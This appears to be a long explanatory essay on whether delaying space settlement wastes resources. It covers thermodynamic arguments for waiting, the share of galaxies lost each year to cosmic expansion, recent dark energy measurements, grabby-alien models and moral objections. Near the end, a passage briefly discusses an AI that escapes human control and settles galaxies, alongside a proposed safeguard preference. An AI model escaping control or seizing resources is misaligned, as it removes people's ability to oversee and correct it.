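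Take two metal blocks, one at 400 degrees above absolute zero and the other at 100, sealed off from the sky. Each needs 1,000 joules to warm by one degree. An engine running between them can power a computer's erasures and push the disorder into the colder block until both blocks are at 250 degrees. Their total entropy rises by

1,000 × ln(250² / (400 × 100)) ≈ 446 joules per degree,

which is room for about 4.7 × 10²⁵ erased bits. The temperature of the sky appears nowhere in this calculation, so waiting for a colder sky gains nothing. All the heat is still in the blocks, so nothing has been lost for later either.

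Bennett and his colleagues showed that the 2017 conclusion follows if a civilisation's fuel can supply work but cannot absorb disorder, so the sky is the only place to dump it. But they replied that the real universe is full of matter far from its maximum entropy. Hanson wrote in his blog post about the reply, *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, that there is no "penalty for early withdrawal". He added that running a computer slowly saves negentropy, since a step that takes twice as long uses roughly half as much, but this is a reason to start early and run slowly.

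### How much of the case for waiting survives

Waiting does help, according to Bennett and his colleagues, once a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has let it all come to the same temperature. Its only remaining source of order is then the difference in temperature between that matter and the sky. The civilisation would get the full benefit by waiting until the sky is coldest, but almost none by using every slight cooling as it happened, because the yield depends on the square of the temperature drop. Halving each drop doubles the number of rounds but quarters the yield of each, so the total halves.

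The metal blocks show how large that benefit could be. Once both have reached 250 degrees, running an engine between them and today's sky would erase about 2 × 10²⁸ bits. Waiting for the coldest sky would raise this to about 2 × 10⁵⁸. The erasures that can be done early without any loss are a negligible part of that total. The 2019 reply removes the reason to be idle now. But if the late benefit is real, a civilisation should still avoid letting its heat escape to the warm sky, and most of its computing would happen late.

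The late benefit is much less certain. Bennett and his colleagues doubted that it would remain under a more realistic cosmology, because radiation becomes too thin to carry heat away quickly and no insulation is perfect. They also warned that the sky might not absorb unlimited heat, in which case neither their model nor the original argument would apply.

Civilisations might also be able to release heat somewhere colder than the sky. Sandberg and his colleagues mentioned in a footnote that giant black holes are already far colder. By their formula, a black hole with the mass of a billion Suns is at about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ kelvin. In principle, a joule of heat dropped into it today would allow about 40 quadrillion times as many bit erasures as a joule released to the sky. Gurses (2026), in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*, likewise lists black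 holes among the few ways to beat the limit set by the sky's present temperature. Hanson had suggested in 2014, in the mailing-list thread *for the fermi paradox fans*, that the time needed to build huge black holes and extract their energy might be the main factor in when civilisations use their negentropy.

Sandberg told the critics that they had summarised his argument fairly, but he and his co-authors do not seem to have published a reply. In *Slysh haloes*, Garrett (2026) cites the objection and looks for civilisations that compute in the cold now. At 550 times the Earth's distance from a star like the Sun, the surroundings are only 12 kelvin. At 10 kelvin, a joule erases thirty times as many bits as at room temperature. However, cold machines need large radiators, about 425 square metres to shed one watt at 12 kelvin. If building material is scarce, small, hot machines close to the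 star are the better choice, according to Wright's analysis.

### Gathering early and using late

Both sides of this dispute want a civilisation to secure resources early. Sandberg and his colleagues describe a civilisation that expands before it sleeps, and Bennett and his colleagues see the cooling sky as another reason to control as much matter as possible. They disagree only about when to use those resources. A late start therefore loses only what disappears before anyone can secure it, such as escaping starlight, gas ejected from galaxies, and galaxies that move out of reach.

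For a civilisation that stayed in the Local Group, this loss could be tiny. The Sun turns about one part in 15 trillion of its mass into light each year. If settlers could eventually convert most of a star's mass into energy, and the chance of survival is 80%, the break-even risk reduction is about 0.000000000005 percentage points. This is about 3,000 times smaller than the 0.000000016 percentage points that still applies to anyone who also wants the distant galaxies. Sandberg later told 80,000 Hours that there are "ticking clocks" in the universe, such as the stars' consumption of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen made mostly in the Big Bang. He called the separation of the galaxies a slow tick and "not super urgent".

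Once resources are secure, postponing their use loses almost nothing. At Ord's rate, spending a thousand years deciding what to do with the galaxies would lose one part in 5 million of them if no probes had left yet, and almost none if probes had already secured them. So questions such as whether digital minds feel anything could wait until after the launch. But sending the probes may settle who controls each galaxy, perhaps permanently. Anyone more worried about a bad division of space than about losing one part in 5 million of it should want the thousand years of thought to come before the launch.

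Sandberg and his colleagues write that the enormous value of a future after aestivation strengthens the astronomical waste argument, because higher stakes make it more important to reduce risk early. The timing of that value affects the choice between speed and safety, but its size does not, because it scales the losses from delay and extinction equally. If nearly all the value comes after a wait of hundreds of billions of years, losing the first year would forfeit almost none of it, while extinction would still forfeit all of it.

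## 2020 to 2026: How much of the universe is lost each year

When a civilisation starts settling space late, most of its permanent losses come from the expansion of space. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) wrote that he did not think this called for "a grand strategy of haste", because the galaxies lost in a year are a tiny share of those that remain, and the share is what matters. He set out the physics a year later in *The Edges of Our Universe*.

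### What people can see and what they can reach

The observable universe contains everything whose light has had time to reach Earth since the Big Bang, 13.8 billion years ago. Its edge is now 46.4 billion light-years away because space kept expanding while the light travelled. The affectable universe extends only 16.5 billion light-years. Both distances are based on where galaxies are now and ignore later expansion.

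The two radii add up to 62.9 billion light-years, which Ord shows is the farthest that light could ever get, even if it had set out at the Big Bang. Such light would by now have covered 46.4 billion light-years and would have 16.5 billion left. It covers about one more light-year each year, so the radius of the observable universe grows by that much and the radius of the affectable universe shrinks by the same amount.

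Every year, the gas that later formed about 25 galaxies comes into view, and about three galaxies become unreachable. The first number is larger because the observable universe has a much larger surface than the reachable region. Nearly all of the loss happened long ago. Light leaving here at the Big Bang could eventually reach anything within 62.9 billion light-years, and only about 2% of that volume is still reachable.

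A ship that has to return cannot travel as far. At almost the speed of light, it could go at most 8.2 billion light-years out and still get back, and even a message sent home from beyond that distance would never arrive.

### One part in 5 billion

The volume of a sphere is proportional to r³, so shortening the radius r by a small amount Δr removes a share of the volume equal to

3Δr / r = 3 / 16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion.

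Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion. He also describes the loss as thousands of stars every second, which matches the rate calculated from the lowest estimate of how many stars the region contains. The highest estimate gives nearly 600,000 a second.

The table gives Ord's figures for longer delays. The last column adds the fall in risk that would justify each delay if the risk of catastrophe is now 20%.

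| Delay | Galaxies lost | Fall in risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 0.016 percentage points |
| 10 million years | 0.2% | 0.16 points |
| 100 million years | 2% | 1.6 points |
| 1 billion years | 20% | 20 points, which is all of it |
| 10 billion years | 80% | No reduction is enough |
| 150 billion years | 99.9999997% | No reduction is enough |

In the long run, distances between groups of galaxies will double every 12 billion years, so about half of the galaxies still within reach will move out of reach every 4 billion years. A year's delay therefore loses roughly the same share of the remaining galaxies whenever it happens, like a discount rate of about 0.00000002% a year. The losses end after some 150 billion years, when only the Local Group's 55 or so galaxies remain within reach. Ord calls the time before that the era of connection and the time after it the era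 of isolation.

Slower ships hardly change these percentages. A fleet that maintains half the speed of light can reach half as far, but its boundary also moves inward half as fast, so a year's delay loses the same share. Ord finds that this holds down to about 2% of the speed of light. Below about 0.2%, ships may be unable to leave the Milky Way, in which case they could reach no other galaxies even without a delay.

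### Lives not lived and galaxies not reached

Bostrom's 2003 figures measure a flow, the people who could be living now on starlight that is going to waste, while Ord counts a stock, the resources that nobody from Earth will ever be able to use. Starlight that isn't used now is lost for good, but most matter can still be used later unless it moves out of reach first.

Bostrom's count applies if settlers must use energy as it arrives and their civilisation ends on a fixed date. If that date is a billion years away, a year's delay loses one part in a billion of the future, and the break-even risk reduction is 0.00000008 percentage points. Ord's count applies if settlers can store resources and use them whenever they like. Delay then only postpones the lives that would have been lived this year. The loss is one part in 5 billion, and the break-even reduction is 0.000000016 percentage points.

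A smaller share can amount to more lives lost. One part in 5 billion of Bostrom's later estimate of 10⁵⁸ lives is 2 × 10⁴⁸ lives a year, two trillion times the 10³⁶ a year in his 2003 count for a single supercluster. The choice between speed and safety, however, depends only on the share lost.

The two counts are also based on different assumptions about the future. If two ships leave a year apart at almost the speed of light, the second starts one light-year behind, and the gap widens as space expands. At the distance that encloses half of the reachable galaxies, the second ship arrives about five years after the first. The delay is about 30 years at the distance that encloses 90% of them, and about 300 years at 99%. It grows without limit toward the edge of the reachable region, and the second ship never reaches the last few galaxies.

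Even light that left today would take some 400 billion years to reach a galaxy that will become unreachable next year. A civilisation that lasts only a billion years would never reach one, so Ord's loss would not affect it. Settlers who lived on starlight would also lose little, since only the galaxy's dimmest stars would still be shining by the time they arrived. The one part in 5 billion is a real loss only for a civilisation that lasts extremely long and can use cold matter.

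Burning stars add to the loss by turning some of the available resources into light that escapes. Ord's figures for the energy in the affectable universe imply that its stars have at most about 20 billion years of light left at their present brightness. For a civilisation that needed starlight but had no fixed end date, a year's delay would waste at least one part in 20 billion of that light, about a quarter of the loss from the shrinking boundary. More would be wasted in distant galaxies, because leaving a year later would make settlers arrive there several years later, though the stars would be dimmer by then. The wasted starlight would hardly matter to settlers who could get their energy from black holes instead.

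### The evidence that dark energy is changing

The yearly loss depends on how space will expand over hundreds of billions of years, which in turn depends on dark energy. Cosmologists describe dark energy by a number w, its pressure divided by its energy density. As space expands, the density of dark energy stays constant if w is exactly −1, falls if w is above −1, and rises if w is below −1. Ord calculated his figures assuming that w is −1.

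The strongest challenge to that assumption comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps galaxies from a telescope in Arizona. Sound waves in the hot early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to be a certain distance apart. Astronomers can work out how fast space was expanding at different times by measuring how large that separation appears at different distances from Earth. Abdul Karim, Aguilar and colleagues (2025) did this in *DESI DR2 Results II* with more than 14 million galaxies and quasars (very bright centres of distant galaxies).

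A constant dark energy fits the DESI measurements well on their own. But the fit requires values that differ by 2.3 sigma from those that astronomers infer from the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the Big Bang. The mismatch is smaller if w can change according to

w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a),

where a is the scale of space, w₀ is the present value of w, and wₐ sets how fast it changes. Abdul Karim and colleagues found that the data favoured a w that used to be below −1 and is now above it. The preference over a constant was 3.1 sigma with DESI and the background radiation. With supernovae added it was between 2.8 and 4.2 sigma, depending on which of three collections they used. Chance alone would produce 4.2 sigma about once in 37,000 tries. Fermilab's *New DESI results strengthen hints that dark energy may evolve* (2025) put it more cautiously, saying that the impact of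 dark energy "may be weakening over time".

### The dispute in 2026

The results from the three supernova collections have since moved closer together. *Supernovae Unite* (Camilleri, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how other teams corrected them. One team improved the brightness measurements and the treatment of dust in the collection that had given 4.2 sigma, lowering its result to about 3.2. Another re-estimated the masses of the galaxies in which the supernovae exploded, which raised the lowest result from 2.8 to 3.2 and lowered the middle one from 3.8 to 3.4.

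Camilleri and colleagues then merged two of the collections into one of 2,884 supernovae and found a 3.3 sigma preference for changing dark energy. The preference was only weak by a Bayesian test, which penalises more flexible models. In *Study of dynamical dark energy*, Wang, Wang and Zhang (2026) tried five formulas for w and got between 2.1 and 3.7 sigma, so the choice of formula does not explain the whole effect.

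The effect also does not depend entirely on one kind of data. When Abbott and colleagues left out each kind in turn, the preference stayed between 2.3 and 3.2 sigma. It was 2.6 sigma without any supernovae, so errors in measuring their brightness cannot be the full explanation.

The most thorough objection came on 30 November, when Efstathiou (2026) defended ΛCDM, the standard model with constant dark energy, in *A precise test of the ΛCDM cosmology with baryon acoustic oscillations*. He split each DESI distance into two parts. The model predicts one almost exactly from the background radiation, and the other depends on how much matter the universe contains.

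The first part agreed with the model at every distance except the nearest, where the discrepancy was 2.2 sigma with the merged supernova collection and 2.9 sigma with the recalibrated one. The second discrepancy fell to 0.6 sigma when he dropped a few nearby supernovae that other surveys had observed. The second part implied slightly less matter than the background radiation does, a difference of about 2 sigma.

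Efstathiou's fit to DESI and the merged collection favored changing dark energy by only 1.6 sigma, while Camilleri and colleagues found 3.3 sigma with the same supernovae. Their fit included the background radiation and his did not. Much of the disagreement is therefore about that small difference in the amount of matter, which could be a sign of changing dark energy or of errors in the data. The difference is 3.1 sigma in one published combination of background measurements and 1.3 sigma in another, which drops an assumption about how much of the background radiation scattered on its way here.

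Astronomers would also have to match the brightness of nearby and distant supernovae to within about 1% before they could be sure. Efstathiou concludes that there is "no compelling case" for abandoning the idea that dark energy is constant. But Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, told Schilling that she was "very convinced" by the evidence that the universe may be expanding differently than expected.

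Efstathiou's objection is a good reason not to treat the change as established. But the hint remains after several corrections and when any one kind of data is left out, so the change deserves a substantial probability. The more radical claim that the acceleration has already stopped has held up less well, and both Lea (2026), in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe*, and Mapping Ignorance's *The universe is still accelerating* (2026) treat it as a false alarm.

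### What other kinds of dark energy would do to the loss

The yearly loss depends on how the universe will expand, and all these measurements are of the past. In the best fit by Camilleri and colleagues, w₀ is −0.861 and wₐ is −0.60. If the formula held for ever, w would rise above −1/3 once space had grown to 1.9 times its present scale, roughly 10 billion years from now. The acceleration would then end, and no galaxy would be permanently out of reach. But the formula is a straight line fitted to past data for convenience, and there is no good reason to trust it that far ahead.

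Ord instead considers various constant values of w. The table shows the results of his formula for the farthest reachable galaxy for some of these values, with his figures for the present amounts of matter and dark energy unchanged.

| w from now on | Farthest reachable galaxy today (billion light-years) | Share lost in a year |
|---|---|---|
| −1.1 | 14.3 | One part in 4.8 billion |
| −1 | 16.5 | One part in 5.5 billion |
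| −0.8 | 23.7 | One part in 7.9 billion |
| −0.5 | 67 | One part in 22 billion |
| −1/3 or above | No limit | None |

If dark energy's equation-of-state parameter is between −1 and −1/3, the expansion of space keeps accelerating and there is still a boundary to the reachable universe, but it is farther away and a year's delay loses less. The risk reduction needed to justify that delay is about 0.00000001 percentage points at −0.8 and about 0.000000004 at −0.5.

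The boundary disappears above −1/3. Dyson's plan for endless life on a finite supply of energy might then work, because the sky would keep getting colder. Ord doubts that settlers could collect unlimited resources, though. Most matter may decay before they reach it, and they would eventually run into other civilisations.

If w stays below −1, the expansion eventually tears apart galaxies, then planets and finally atoms, an event called the Big Rip. If w were −1.1, this would happen in about 115 billion years. Each year of delay would use up one part in 115 billion of that time, much less than the one part in 4.8 billion lost each year as the boundary shrinks, so the deadline would add little to the case for haste. But it would rule out any plan to wait 1.4 trillion years for a colder sky. The recent fits give little support to a rip, since they put w above −1 today.

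A collapse would require a stranger change, in which dark energy stops pushing space apart and starts pulling it together. If the collapse came 20 billion years from now, settlers who were still spreading out would lose about four parts in 20 billion of the future's value by delaying a year, or one part in 5 billion, the same as Ord's figure. For a year's delay to lose a thousandth of that value, the collapse would have to be only about 4,000 years away, and no evidence suggests it is that close.

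Uncertainty about dark energy tends to favour patience on the total view. Suppose the boundary is equally likely to be where Ord puts it or ten times as far away. The larger universe would contain a thousand times as many reachable galaxies, so it would account for nearly all the expected value. The share of its galaxies lost to a year's delay would be a tenth of Ord's figure, so the break-even risk reduction would also be close to a tenth of his.

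## 2021 to 2026: What other civilisations would change

The calculations so far assume that nobody else is settling space. If other civilisations are expanding too, they could take galaxies that humanity would otherwise have reached, so humanity would lose more by delaying. But they might also make good use of whatever humanity left behind, in which case less would be lost through human extinction than Bostrom supposed.

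### The grabby aliens model

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) models "grabby" civilisations using only three parameters. These civilisations expand in every direction at the same speed, visibly change the regions they take, and prevent new civilisations like ours from arising there. They last until another grabby civilisation displaces them. As in Hanson's 1998 race model, a few that keep spreading matter more than any number that stay at home.

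One is a power, n, which describes how steeply the chance of such a civilisation arising grows with time. Evolution may have to pass several "hard steps", each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than a planet's lifetime. The chance of passing n hard steps within a time T is proportional to Tⁿ. (Cancer researchers use the same formula, because a cell typically needs six or seven rare mutations to become cancerous.) When a planet passes them all, the gaps between steps tend to be about equal, and the time left at the end tends to be about as long as one gap. Earth's habitable period will last about 5.4 billion years in total. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests 12 or 13 steps, and about 1.1 billion years remain, which suggests four. After some corrections, Hanson and colleagues take 6 as their middle value for n and consider anything from 3 to 12 plausible.

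Another parameter sets how soon grabby civilisations appear. Hanson and colleagues estimate it by assuming that humanity appeared at a typical time for a grabby civilisation to start, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang. They argue that this date is useful evidence even if our descendants never become grabby.

The last parameter is the speed of expansion, which they infer from the empty sky. Slow expanders would be visible long before they arrived, as patches usually much larger than the full Moon. If expanders move at nearly the speed of light, their light arrives only shortly before they do, so few civilisations see them coming. Since astronomers see no such patches, any grabby aliens probably travel at more than half the speed of light.

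### Why humanity looks early

About 95% of stars will outlast the Sun, some lasting two thousand times as long. With six hard steps (n = 6), a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to produce a civilisation. Most civilisations should therefore appear on long-lived planets in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99% would arrive after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

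"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" (2021) explains why humanity might have arrived so early. If expanding, or "grabby", civilisations will soon fill the universe, they will leave no empty planets where others could evolve much later than we did, so our early arrival is no longer surprising.

"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" (2021) estimates that grabby civilisations already hold 40–50% of the universe, and that each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Humanity's descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. Even the largest territory would be only about a thousandth of Ord's affectable universe. If these estimates are right, the cosmic endowment is far smaller than it would be in an empty universe.

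### Reasoning from our own position

Tristan Cook rebuilt the model with eight uncertain parameters in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*. He found that the answer depends on how people should reason from their own existence (anthropic reasoning).

Suppose our universe is equally likely to be crowded or sparse. If it is crowded, 100 civilisations arise, ten of them as early as ours. If it is sparse, two arise, one of them as early as ours. Under the self-sampling assumption, we reason as if we were a random pick from the civilisations that actually exist. Our chance of being this early is then 10% in the crowded universe and 50% in the sparse one, so our early date makes the sparse universe five times as likely as the crowded one. Under the self-indication assumption, we reason as if we were a random pick from all the civilisations that might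 have existed. The crowded universe has ten early civilisations and the sparse one has one, so the crowded universe becomes ten times as likely as the sparse one.

Cook found that, under the self-indication assumption, humanity would almost certainly meet grabby civilisations if it expanded. Under the self-sampling assumption, which Hanson and colleagues implicitly use, he put the chance that none are within reach at about 85%. He also considered which universe people should act as if they were in, given how much their choices would achieve in each. On this approach, someone who holds the total view should act as if nearby grabby civilisations almost certainly exist, but number only about 40 in a region the size of the affectable universe.

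Cook's 85% contradicts Hanson and colleagues because a deadline is only one possible explanation for humanity's early arrival. There may instead be few hard steps, or planets around long-lived stars may be uninhabitable. Hanson replied in *Cook’s Critique of Our Earliness Argument* that Cook had practically assumed the latter. Cook's starting estimates put the longest habitable lifetime at around 10 billion years, although the median planet lasts 5,000 billion. When Cook tried a starting estimate centred on 500 billion years, the chance of being alone fell to roughly 60%. The disagreement is mostly about whether life can arise around small, dim stars, which astronomers may eventually settle.

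It is harder to decide whom to count. Hanson and colleagues count only civilisations that have not yet expanded. The inhabitants of grabby civilisations would be far more numerous and would mostly live later, so if Hanson and colleagues counted them too, the fact that we live outside such a civilisation would be evidence against the model.

### Doubts about the hard steps and the empty sky

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) questions whether evolution had to pass any hard steps. Humans may have appeared late because geological processes took billions of years to make the Earth's surface suitable for complex life. Without hard steps, the timing of humanity's arrival needs little explanation. *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015) tried three models without hard steps, and in all of them humanity arrived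 slightly early but well within the normal range.

Expanding aliens could still exist without the hard steps. In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, Kipping (2026) assumes only that galaxies produce self-spreading technology at a constant rate from some starting date, and that it spreads at a given speed. If it spreads at a tenth of the speed of light, half the universe would be full by now even if only one galaxy in a million had ever produced it. At nearly the speed of light, one in a billion would be enough. Since nobody has filled the Milky Way, such technology is probably rarer than that, or nobody launches it.

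The inference about speed also depends on aliens being easy to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) suggests that they may expand quietly, and they might also lie dormant. Hanson and colleagues accept that alien regions might look only subtly different. If so, the aliens could be expanding more slowly, and astronomers might see the edges of their territories as long circular arcs across the sky. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) also recommends searching very distant regions, but notes that a mostly occupied universe with an empty patch around us fits poorly with the principle that the universe looks much the same everywhere.

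Expanding neighbours are therefore a serious possibility, but Hanson and colleagues' estimates of where they are and when they will arrive deserve little confidence.

### What a year's delay loses to neighbours

Suppose that equal rivals start at a distance D from humanity in every direction, that everyone sets out together, and that all expand at speed s. They meet halfway, so humanity gets a sphere of radius D/2. If humanity starts t years late, its rivals have already covered a distance st, and the two sides split what is left. The radius is then (D − st)/2. It has shrunk by the fraction st/D, and the volume has shrunk by about

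3st/D.

If D is a billion light-years and s is close to the speed of light, a year's delay loses 3 parts in a billion. This is about 16 times the loss from the expansion of space, but still tiny. With an 80% chance of survival, the break-even risk reduction is 0.00000024 percentage points. If there were only about 40 civilisations in the affectable universe, neighbours would be roughly 10 billion light-years apart, and a year's delay would lose less than twice as much as on Ord's figures.

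Real neighbours would set out at different times, so the loss depends on the gap that remains between their frontier and ours. Two frontiers closing a gap D at speed s each will meet after a time T = D/2s, so the loss from a delay t can also be written as 3t/2T. Hanson and colleagues' range for T, from 200 million to 2 billion years, gives a break-even reduction of between 0.0000006 and 0.00000006 points. A year's delay would lose a thousandth of humanity's share only if the meeting were 1,500 years away, and Cook thinks contact within a thousand years is very unlikely.

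The formula also treats all volume as equally valuable and assumes that borders stay where the frontiers meet. If the stronger side could conquer the weaker, humanity might eventually lose everything by starting late. If the two sides expand at different speeds, s in the formula is the rivals' speed. Waiting for better ships still helps, but less than in an empty universe. If rivals are a billion light-years away and expand at 80% of light speed, raising humanity's speed from 80% to 81% makes up for nearly 8 million years of delay, compared with almost 200 million in an empty universe.

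### If others would settle what humanity leaves

So far, a galaxy has counted as lost when another civilisation takes it. On the total view, the loss is only the difference in value between our use of the galaxy and theirs, as it is with rival settlers from Earth. The same applies to human extinction if another civilisation would settle the galaxies instead. Writing in 2007, the Bayesian Investor Blog's author remarked that Bostrom's conclusion would fail if most of the universe were very probably occupied already, but saw no good argument for thinking so.

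Suppose humanity died out and other civilisations settled a share q of the resources it would otherwise have had. If they got a times as much value from each galaxy as humanity would have, extinction would lose a fraction 1 − qa of the future's value. The table uses 84% for q and leaves out the deaths of people alive today.

| Others' use of a galaxy | a | Value lost through extinction |
|---|---|---|
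| As bad as ours is good | −1 | 184% |
| Worthless | 0 | 100% |
| Half as good | 0.5 | 58% |
| Equally good | 1 | 16% |
| Half as good again | 1.5 | None (a gain of 26%) |

The 84% comes from a 2025 series of forum posts that began with *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, which also gives a more conservative estimate of 64%. Both estimates rely on a disputed idea about decisions. In a large enough universe, exact copies of a person may face the same choice and make it the same way. Someone who counts the copies' choices along with their own should give extra weight to universes where civilisations are common, because those contain more copies. According to the series, most of humanity's share would still stay empty for people who count only the direct effects of their actions. Ord, whom the opening post quotes, also thinks humanity is more likely than not to be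 alone in the affectable universe.

A replacement might even come from Earth, which should stay habitable for about another billion years. The opening post quotes the philosopher William MacAskill's view that one could reasonably assign a 90% chance to another technological species evolving here. Suppose that species took 100 million years to evolve and shared our values. With no neighbours, the delay would lose 2% of the galaxies on Ord's figures, so human extinction would reduce the future's expected value by only about 12%. With rivals a billion light-years away and moving at nearly the speed of light, the delay alone would lose 27%.

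### Would they do better or worse?

Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz argue in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that settlement by other civilisations would probably be worse than settlement by our descendants. What people value on reflection may depend on human culture and the human brain, so our descendants are more likely than aliens to share those values. The researcher Brian Tomasik adds that humans seem unusually compassionate towards animals, though he isn't sure to what extent.

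The 2025 series starts from the opposite presumption, that humanity is not special. Any species that settles galaxies may have undergone similar selection, and nobody knows enough about aliens to predict that they would differ greatly from us. MacAskill also considers it reasonable to think alien civilisations would be about as valuable as ours.

Some of the writers quoted in the opening post give reasons to consider that aliens would do better than humans, though none says so outright. Anthony DiGiovanni points to factory farming, genocide and humans' unusual aggression compared with other primates. Simon Knutsson suggested that a species might have to be more cooperative than humans to settle space. Tomasik replied that such a species might instead keep order through authoritarian rule or fierce loyalty to its own group.

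Ignorance about aliens gives people a reason to set *a* near 1 only if they are unsure what is valuable. Those who are confident in their own values, and think their descendants will keep them, have good reason to set it lower.

The break-even risk reduction changes less than one might expect from the table, because good neighbours reduce the loss from delay as well as the loss from extinction. If they are a billion light-years away and use galaxies half as well as humanity would, a year's delay loses 50% as much value as it would without them, and extinction loses 58% as much. The break-even reduction therefore falls slightly, from 0.00000024 to 0.00000021 points.

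### From survival to quality

Neighbours matter much more to the choice between raising humanity's chance of survival and improving its future if it survives. Suppose that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and that its future would be worth 100. Raising the chance by one percentage point adds 1 if space would otherwise stay empty, but only 0.16 if equally good neighbours would take 84% of humanity's share if it died out. Making humanity's future 1% better adds 0.8 in both cases. The improvement is therefore worth slightly less than the extra chance of survival without neighbours, but five times as much with them.

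The 2025 series draws this conclusion and recommends giving much lower priority to nuclear and biological extinction risks, except for the sake of people alive now. That goes too far for anyone unsure about aliens, because with a 50% chance that space is empty, the extra point of survival is still worth 0.58.

The same reasoning separates two catastrophes that Bostrom's argument treats alike. If a pandemic kills everyone, the galaxies remain available to others. An AI that escaped human control might settle them and keep everyone else out. *Alien colonization of Earth’s impact*, a forum discussion, uses an estimate by the researcher Lukas Finnveden that aliens would eventually take about 70% of what humanity left. Preventing extinction would then save only the other 30% of the value, if aliens used their share as well as we would. Preventing an AI takeover would save all of it, about three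 times as much, if the AI's use of the galaxies would be worthless. The ratio would be higher if the AI filled its galaxies with suffering, and lower if aliens made poorer use of theirs.

For this reason the series proposes a "Plan B" for AI safety, which would give early AI systems an active preference against settling space. If people lost control of the systems, the galaxies would at least stay open to somebody else. People could remove the preference once they were able to correct the systems reliably. If that took a century, humanity would lose about 3 parts in 10 million of its share to neighbours a billion light-years away.

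## 2018 to 2026: Moral objections to calling unused resources a loss

Keeping galaxies available for somebody else matters only if using them is better than leaving them unused. Critics of Bostrom's argument dispute that it is. If they are right, delaying settlement by a year may lose nothing or even be a gain. Some of their objections would also weaken the case for preventing extinction.

### A loss without a victim

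Late settlement deprives nobody, because the people who would have lived on the unused starlight never exist. This makes it different from a hospital letting vaccines spoil, which leaves existing people without them. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, quotes the philosopher John Broome's remark that if a woman had never lived, "there would have been no her for it to be worse for".

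Bostrom calls the loss an "opportunity cost", a good that could have existed but does not. He does not claim that the loss has a victim, and on the total view it counts whether or not anyone suffers from it. The word "waste" suggests something more, because people waste things that somebody needed or that had a purpose, and starlight has no purpose. The title of Bostrom's paper therefore makes his conclusion sound more obvious than it is, and a reader who sees no loss in an unlived life has no reason to accept the word "waste".

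The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, in *In defense of stakes sensitivity*, doubts that the absence of a victim matters when a happy person is never created. People can avoid creating a miserable child for that child's sake, even though the child then never exists. Chappell argues that they can likewise have a reason to create a happy person for that person's sake. Not everyone will accept the parallel, because only the choice to create a miserable child would leave someone with a complaint.

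If only people alive today count, and none of them would live to benefit from settlement, a year's delay loses nothing, so any reduction in risk justifies waiting. A more moderate view gives a little weight to people who might never exist. Gottlieb uses a cautious estimate of 10¹⁵ future people. Even if each counted a thousandth as much as a living person, together they would count more than a hundred times as much as the present population.

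Extinction would have victims, since everyone alive would die. Kaczmarek and Beard argue in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?* that it could also wrong the dead. On their account, if someone makes a great sacrifice so that others can achieve something better, those others wrong that person by failing to pursue it. This may be a reason to keep humanity going, but it is hardly a reason to settle space quickly, since a soldier's death for later generations would not be in vain if they reached the stars a year late.

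### People as containers and stars as fuel

*Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, a review on the philosopher Rupert Read's website, uses the example of 100 people who each have 100 units of happiness, or 10,000 in all. On the total view, a world of 20,000 people with one unit each would be better. People seem to matter on this view only as containers for happiness, and stars only as fuel for making more containers. The astrophysicist and journalist Adam Becker makes a similar complaint in his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*. According to Manuel Del Río Rodríguez's notes on the book, Becker calls utilitarianism "ethical Taylorism", after the engineer who timed factory workers to make them more productive.

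Chappell replies that a utilitarian can care about each person separately. Someone who rescues five swimmers instead of one may do it out of concern for each of the five, without caring about an abstract total. The reply is convincing for people who already exist, but less so for the future inhabitants of an empty galaxy, whom nobody can yet have in mind as individuals.

Other critics are concerned about the places themselves. The environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston argued in 1986 that people should respect any natural place distinctive enough to deserve a name, even a lifeless one. Gottlieb discusses a narrower argument by the philosopher Ian Stoner, that people have some reason not to disturb objects of scientific value. Gottlieb thinks the safety humanity would gain from settlement outweighs this reason. His reply is weaker if Thorstad is right that settlement would add little safety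 for many millennia. Stoner's argument also supports studying places before using them, which takes time but need not rule out settlement.

Suppose an untouched galaxy is worth half as much as a settled one. Settling it then adds half as much value as Bostrom assumes. This halves both the loss from delay and the loss from extinction, so the break-even risk reduction stays at 0.000000016 percentage points. If untouched galaxies are worth more than settled ones, there is no reason to settle them.

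A limit on use would make more difference. In 2019 the astronomer Martin Elvis and the philosopher Tony Milligan proposed that people develop at most an eighth of the solar system and leave the rest as wilderness. They chose an eighth because growth leaves little time to stop after that. At 3.5% growth a year, three more doublings would use up everything in about 60 years.

If settlers applied the same limit to the affectable universe, they could choose the nearest eighth of the galaxies, all within about 8 billion light-years. If they could travel at nearly the speed of light, they could wait roughly 12 billion years before any of those galaxies moved out of reach. A year's delay would waste some starlight, but it would not put any of the chosen galaxies out of reach.

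### War in space

Bostrom counted the lives lost for each second of delay. In a 2018 paper on space colonisation and suffering risks, Torres concluded that every second of delay is "immensely desirable". The philosopher John Danaher sets out Torres's argument step by step in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018). Hobbes, writing in the seventeenth century, thought that people without a government would fall into a war of all against all, because they compete for resources, fear one another and want a reputation for violence. He thought only a powerful state, which he called Leviathan, could keep the peace.

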